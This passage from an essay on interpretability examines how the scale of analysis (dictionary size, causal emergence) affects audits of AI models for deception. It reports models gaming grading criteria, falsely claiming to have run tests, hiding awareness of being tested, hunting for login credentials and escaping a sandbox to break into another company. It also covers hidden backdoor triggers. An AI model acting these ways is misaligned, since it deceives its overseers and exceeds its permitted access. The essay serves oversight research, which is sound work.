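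Realists and pluralists can therefore disagree about something definite, namely whether a network's implicit cutoff is sharp. If it is, the network has a finest scale of its own, and latents that split more finely than that are artefacts. Pluralists would still be right that researchers can choose among coarser descriptions. If the cutoff is gradual, or differs from one part of the network to another, there may be no single finest scale.

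Greenspan and colleagues don't expect one canonical way to coarse-grain a network. In a language model, scale could mean the length of text that a feature depends on, from a single token to the topic of a whole document, or how strongly a pattern varies across inputs. These two definitions may give different orderings. They treat settings such as dictionary size as controls that influence the result, not as the network's scale.

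Relevance also depends on the behaviour one wants to preserve. A feature may be irrelevant to average prediction loss but essential to whether the model deceives a user. In physics, *dangerously irrelevant* quantities shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list these among the ways their approach could fail. A rare hidden trigger in a language model could be such a case, since it would hardly change the average loss. So even a theory designed to find the model's own scales still depends on which question is asked.

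Most of this is still a proposal, though the physics and some theory of idealised networks are established. For instance, in certain limits where layers are infinitely wide, the network's behaviour is fully determined by a *kernel*, a function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. Ranking the kernel's patterns by strength then gives a natural order of importance. Researchers have also seen gaps in the strengths of such patterns in trained networks, which could indicate an implicit cutoff.

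Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, are the clearest practical example of a scale hierarchy. Coarse shapes survive more noise than fine textures do, so the noise level works as a scale. But engineers build these noise levels into training, and language models aren't trained to coarse-grain text in this way. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that modern networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. They hope to develop a toy model with a known hierarchy and then a general tool for real models, but neither exists yet.

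### Computing a best scale

Erik Hoel's theory of *causal emergence* is a more direct attempt to compute which scale is privileged. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures how much a system's state determines what happens next. One sets the system to each of its states equally often and records the results. The *effective information* (EI) is the uncertainty about the next state that knowing the starting state removes:

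$$EI = H(\text{next state}) - H(\text{next state} \mid \text{starting state})$$

where $H$ is measured in bits. If grouping states together raises this number, Hoel says that the coarser description has more causal power, and the best scale is the one with the highest EI.

His example has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves to one of those three at random, with equal probability. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. If one sets each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the start leaves no uncertainty for state 4 and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits for the others, so

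$$EI = 2 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1.58 \approx 0.81$$

We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 into one state, A, and call state 4 B. Each of these two states always leads to itself. If we set A and B equally often, the next state has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. EI is therefore 1 bit, higher than for the full description. Hoel compares this with an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages but sends them reliably.

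### Which interventions to count

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the gain is a matter of normalisation (*Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*). Setting A and B equally often puts the system in state 4 half the time, while setting the four original states equally often puts it there only a quarter of the time. The two calculations therefore use different experiments. The table compares them, with two more groupings added:

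| Grouping | EI, each group set equally often | Information, each original state set equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 separate | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 2 together | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 1, 2 and 3 together | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The coarse description loses its advantage if we use the same experiment at every scale, whichever of the two experiments we choose. For example, setting state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time gives 1 bit for the four-state description too. As Aaronson points out, anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one, so the detailed state can never be less informative when both are compared under the same experiment.

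Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* that using the same experiment at both scales gives absurd results. Suppose a light switch fully controls a bulb, but 999 out of every 1,000 arrangements of the switch's atoms count as "up". If we set each arrangement equally often, the switch is almost always up, and its position carries only about 0.01 bits of information about the bulb. Yet flipping the switch always turns the bulb on or off. Hoel thinks the strength of this relationship shouldn't depend on how many atomic arrangements count as each position, and that a proper experiment would try "up" and "down" equally often.

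This is a good reason to allow different experiments for different questions, but a weaker reason to think that comparing their results reveals the system's own best scale. Asking about switch positions is different from asking about atoms, and the higher EI for positions partly reflects the choice to try each position equally often. Hoel accepts that nobody has proved EI is the only correct measure of causation.

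A critique from Caltech, *Causal Emergence* (2022), separately argues that interventions on Hoel's coarse variables can be ambiguous. In the last row of the table, for example, setting the system to "3 or 4" has different effects depending on which of the two states one picks. Grouping 1, 2 and 3 avoids the problem because all three have the same effects, but Hoel's theory also allows groups whose members have different effects.

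Later versions of the theory have moved away from a single best scale based on EI. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) concedes that average EI shows no emergence when states are weighted by how often they naturally occur, though it finds emergence with many other measures. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, lists reliance on EI as a weakness of the original theory. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, argue that even simple systems can have a hierarchy of scales that contribute to their causal workings. Other researchers, as *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) explains, also require coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy, which someone has to choose.

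Hoel hoped that measuring EI in ever larger groups of neurons would reveal whether brains work at the level of single neurons or of ensembles. In an artificial network, researchers can set the neurons directly, but the choice of experiment matters even more. A layer of 512 on-off neurons has about $10^{154}$ states, and putting the layer in each state equally often would mostly produce patterns that never occur when the network processes text. Using the patterns that do occur is more realistic, but then a coarser description can at best score as high as the full one. In the table's last column, the measure still rules out the grouping that mixes states 3 and 4, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the other three.

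## What an interpretability audit should report across scales

Auditors of an AI model usually have a specific question, such as whether the model deceives its users. This partly solves the problem of scale, because they can look for the parts that matter to that behaviour and ignore the rest. But the answer can still depend on the dictionary size, and readers can't tell whether it does if they see results for only one size.

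### How developers look inside their models

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. For the card on Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers listed concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and found latents for them by comparing pairs of contrasting texts. They then sampled transcripts during the later stages of training and flagged any on which one of these latents was active above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one of them, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade its work.

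The method found problems that Anthropic sometimes went on to fix. However, its description gives the SAE's layer without the number of latents, and mentions no second dictionary. Readers therefore can't tell whether "strategic manipulation" would remain a single latent in a larger dictionary or split into several with different effects.

Anthropic has since made more use of natural language autoencoders, which have no dictionary. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that the outputs of SAEs are complex and "don't speak for themselves". One copy of the model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that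 during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 used the same tool. In one transcript, the model wrote that its new game strategy had won in test runs, although it had no way to run any. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

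Written descriptions can also be coarse or fine, since "a conversation about health" and "a graded conversation about health" could describe the same activations. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Anthropic warns that the descriptions may contain invented details, and it gives more weight to a concept that appears consistently at several tokens. Asking for shorter and longer descriptions and seeing which claims remain would be roughly equivalent to trying several dictionary sizes.

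*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how far Anthropic relies on such tools. The interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but it now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Monitors that work by turning activations into text already run in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

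Some investigations use no internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of interpretability or activations in METR's or OpenAI's reports. METR couldn't query the main model afterwards. Developers would need to keep either the model or a copy of its activations for investigators to check a finding at a second scale.

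### Safety findings that may not recur

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They published examples of safety-related latents, such as ones for deception and for errors in code. An outside reader compared the examples from the smallest and largest SAEs and found that 7 of the 22 listed for the smallest had a counterpart among those listed for the largest.

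The 15 missing latents may not have disappeared. The lists were probably not exhaustive, and another researcher was 80% confident that at least some of the missing latents had counterparts that Anthropic hadn't listed. Checking would have required Anthropic's help. The tally is therefore weak evidence about how many latents persist, but it shows that readers of a list of findings can't distinguish a latent that vanished from one that nobody looked for. Even a confirmed disappearance would be ambiguous, because narrower latents could have absorbed the broad one, as happened with "starts with S".

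### How rare a concept a dictionary can find

Templeton and colleagues also measured how common a concept must be before an SAE has a latent for it. They took the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, estimated how often each appeared in the training data, and checked whether each dictionary had a matching latent. With $n$ live latents, a dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was roughly

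$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were live, so the rarest concepts it could capture were those that occur about once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens takes about a billion live latents. The dictionary can easily miss information that the model has. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

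The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues suggests that the relation between dictionary size and the lowest feature frequency covered depends on how feature frequencies are distributed. If they follow a power law with exponent 2, the lowest frequency covered is inversely proportional to the dictionary size, which matches what Templeton and colleagues measured. With an exponent of 1.2, reaching features a tenth as common would take a dictionary 100,000 times as large, rather than 10 times. SAEs can do better than the principle guarantees, but auditors should measure the relation for their own dictionary instead of assuming it is inverse.

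They can then work out how much a failed search is worth. Suppose an auditor initially thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't represent some deceptive plan. If the model does, the dictionary has a latent for it with probability $q$, and the auditor would recognise that latent. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the model represents the plan is

$$\frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

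This is about 5% if $q$ is 0.95, but 29% if $q$ is 0.6, as it is for the boroughs. If the concept is so rare that $q$ is only 0.05, the probability is still 49%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing from the search.

An auditor can find rare concepts with less compute by changing the text used to train the SAE. A behaviour that appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text might appear once in 100,000 tokens of text written to provoke it. By the inverse rule, a dictionary 10,000 times smaller would be enough. But this helps only with behaviours that someone has thought of provoking.

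### A reporting list

Published work recommends a few of the items below, though not always for audits. I inferred the others from the evidence on clustering, SAEs and parameter decomposition.

| What to report | What it helps to establish | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tried, including dictionary sizes, sparsity, layers, training text and the version of the model | Which other results the auditor could have got | Inference |
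| Number of live parts at each setting | Whether the number of parts settles | Inference from the test by Bushnaq and colleagues |
| Share of parts with a match at every larger size | Whether parts return when the size changes | Inference from the tests by Peng and colleagues |
| Agreement between random seeds | Whether parts return when only chance changes | Morea recommends the equivalent for partitions of graphs |
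| The same measurements on a null model | How much of the result chance would produce | Inference from studies of neuron graphs and SAEs |
| Causal effect at each setting | Whether the parts do causal work | Williams and colleagues recommend judging decompositions partly by interventions |
| A map from coarse parts to fine ones | Whether two findings are the same mechanism at different scales | Greenspan and colleagues want tools to track how features combine across resolutions |
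| The rarest behaviour that the search would probably find | How much "not found" is worth | Inference from the measurements by Templeton and colleagues |

An audit often needs to report a causal effect as a curve over steering strength, not as a single number. Anthropic's researchers *steered* Claude Mythos Preview by adding a latent's direction to the activations or subtracting it. In one test, they steered with a latent for "unsafe and risky code" on a transcript in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Subtracting the direction reduced the searching, because the model tried ordinary methods instead. Adding a moderate amount also reduced it, because the model refused more often. In some other cases, adding a little made the bad behaviour more common and adding more led to refusals.

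Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both an action and a negative judgement of it. A larger dictionary might separate the two, and steering each alone could then have a simpler effect, so this latent is a good candidate for testing at a second scale.

The model version matters because the effects of individual latents often changed later in training, so results from an early version may not apply to the one users get. All the activations in the white-box analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1 came from an early version.

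A detection rate doesn't measure a causal effect. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. A judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10, and 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount good behaviour in the tests.

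Detection rates also change with scale. If each latent flags the top 1% of ordinary transcripts, ten unrelated latents together flag nearly 10%. A larger dictionary could therefore make deception look more common just because it has more latents for it. To compare dictionary sizes fairly, auditors should set thresholds so that each dictionary's deception latents together flag the same share of ordinary transcripts.

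### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor wants to know whether a model claims to have done work it hasn't done. The model does this on 20% of 1,000 tasks designed to tempt it. The auditor trains SAEs of three sizes, with three seeds per size, chooses the relevant latents using a separate set of transcripts, and then ablates them.

| | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
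|---|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 16,000 | 110,000 | 500,000 |
| Live latents with a match at every larger size | 60% | 45% | not applicable |
| Live latents with a match in both other seeds | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Latents linked to false claims of work | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| What activates them | Any untrue statement, including fiction | Claims of work not done | Claims about tests, sources, calculations or files |
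| Present with all three seeds | Yes | Yes | 3 of the 4 |
| False claims after ablating them all | 18% | 8% | 7% |
| False claims after ablating random latents that are equally active | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Frequency at which a concept has an even chance of a latent | 1 in 17,000 tokens | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 550,000 |

SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model have no latents that distinguish false claims from true ones. The four latents in the largest dictionary cover 93% of the tokens where the middle dictionary's single latent is active.

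The auditor can conclude that some part of the model contributes to false claims of work, because that part appears at two dictionary sizes, mostly reappears with a different seed, and has a much larger effect than random latents. The single latent in the middle dictionary and the group of four in the largest are probably the same mechanism at two levels of detail, since they are active on nearly the same text and ablating either has nearly the same effect.

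Using only the smallest dictionary, the auditor would have found no clear causal effect, because with 1,000 tasks a difference of two percentage points is about what chance alone would produce. A monitor based on that dictionary's one relevant latent would also have raised alarms about novelists.

The table doesn't show whether the model has one mechanism for false claims or four. The number of live latents keeps growing with the size of the dictionary, so there is no sign of a privileged scale, even though this finding holds at two sizes. The auditor also can't say that the mechanism accounts for all the false claims, because 7% to 8% of tasks still produce a false claim after ablation.

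Suppose the auditor also looks for a latent that makes the model lie when it sees a secret phrase, and finds none. If the phrase appears once in 50 million tokens of the SAE's training text, it is about 90 times too rare to have an even chance of a latent in the largest dictionary. The auditor should then report that the search would probably have missed such a trigger, not that the model has none.

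### The cost of several scales

Training several SAEs on a large model can take only a little more compute than training the largest one alone. For a fixed amount of text, the compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to its number of latents, and all the SAEs can use the same recorded activations. In the example, the middle dictionary takes an eighth as much compute as the largest, and the smallest takes a sixty-fourth, so adding both to an audit that already uses the largest raises the training compute by about 14%.

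Extra seeds at the largest size use most of the compute. Training all three sizes with three seeds each takes about 3.4 times as much compute as a single run at the largest size. Using three seeds for the two smaller sizes and one for the largest takes 1.4 times as much. However, a single seed can't show how well seeds agree at the largest size, and the report should include this limitation.

Smaller dictionaries can show whether a finding persists and how coarse parts relate to fine ones, but they don't help find rarer behaviours. An auditor who already has the largest dictionary they can afford would do better to spend remaining money on text that provokes those behaviours.

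People's time may limit an audit more than computing power does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of latent activations to interpret. Auditors could reserve the full set of checks for findings that would change a decision, such as evidence a developer relies on to release a model.

### Fixing the scales in advance

Testing several scales also gives people more results to choose from. A developer could cite the dictionary in which a deception latent has no clear effect, while a critic could cite the one with the most alarming label. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 14% across three independent tests and 40% across ten.

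If an audit reports only one scale, a developer can try several in private and publish the most convenient. It is better to choose the scales before seeing any results, then publish the results from all of them, including any that disagree. The auditor can still add scales later if the report labels them as exploratory.

However, a standard that fixes the number of latents may be the wrong one. A dictionary with a million latents can be fine-grained for a small model and coarse for a large one, and many of its latents may never be active. A standard could instead require a search to find, for example, at least half of a set of test concepts that each occur once in a million tokens. Auditors would then use whatever dictionary size met this requirement, and "not found" would mean roughly the same thing across models.

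Another option is to choose the scale that works best on a task with known answers. This fits *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes working directly on practical problems and judging progress by empirical feedback. An auditor could deliberately train copies of a model to misbehave and see which dictionary size best reveals the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tools on a benchmark of this kind, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had made misaligned. Agents with a natural language autoencoder did better than the baselines.

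The best scale can depend on the task, though. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes an experiment on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct that varied the length of text each latent describes. It compared an ordinary SAE, which works on single tokens, with one that works on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. In one conversation, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The most active latents in the ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the most active one in the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

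The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two SAEs. Latents from single tokens were better for identifying a particular turn among ten, scoring 95% against 74%. But it chose the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time as the more complete description of the turn. An auditor might therefore use the single-token SAE to look for a leaked password and the turn-averaged SAE to look for a pattern of dishonesty.

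Planted behaviours may also be cruder or more common than those that arise by accident, so a dictionary that finds them could miss the accidental ones. To guard against this, an auditor could choose the scale using some planted behaviours and test it on others that differ in kind and frequency. The auditor could then fix that scale for the real audit, along with one coarser and one finer, to make it easy to spot findings that hold only at the chosen scale.
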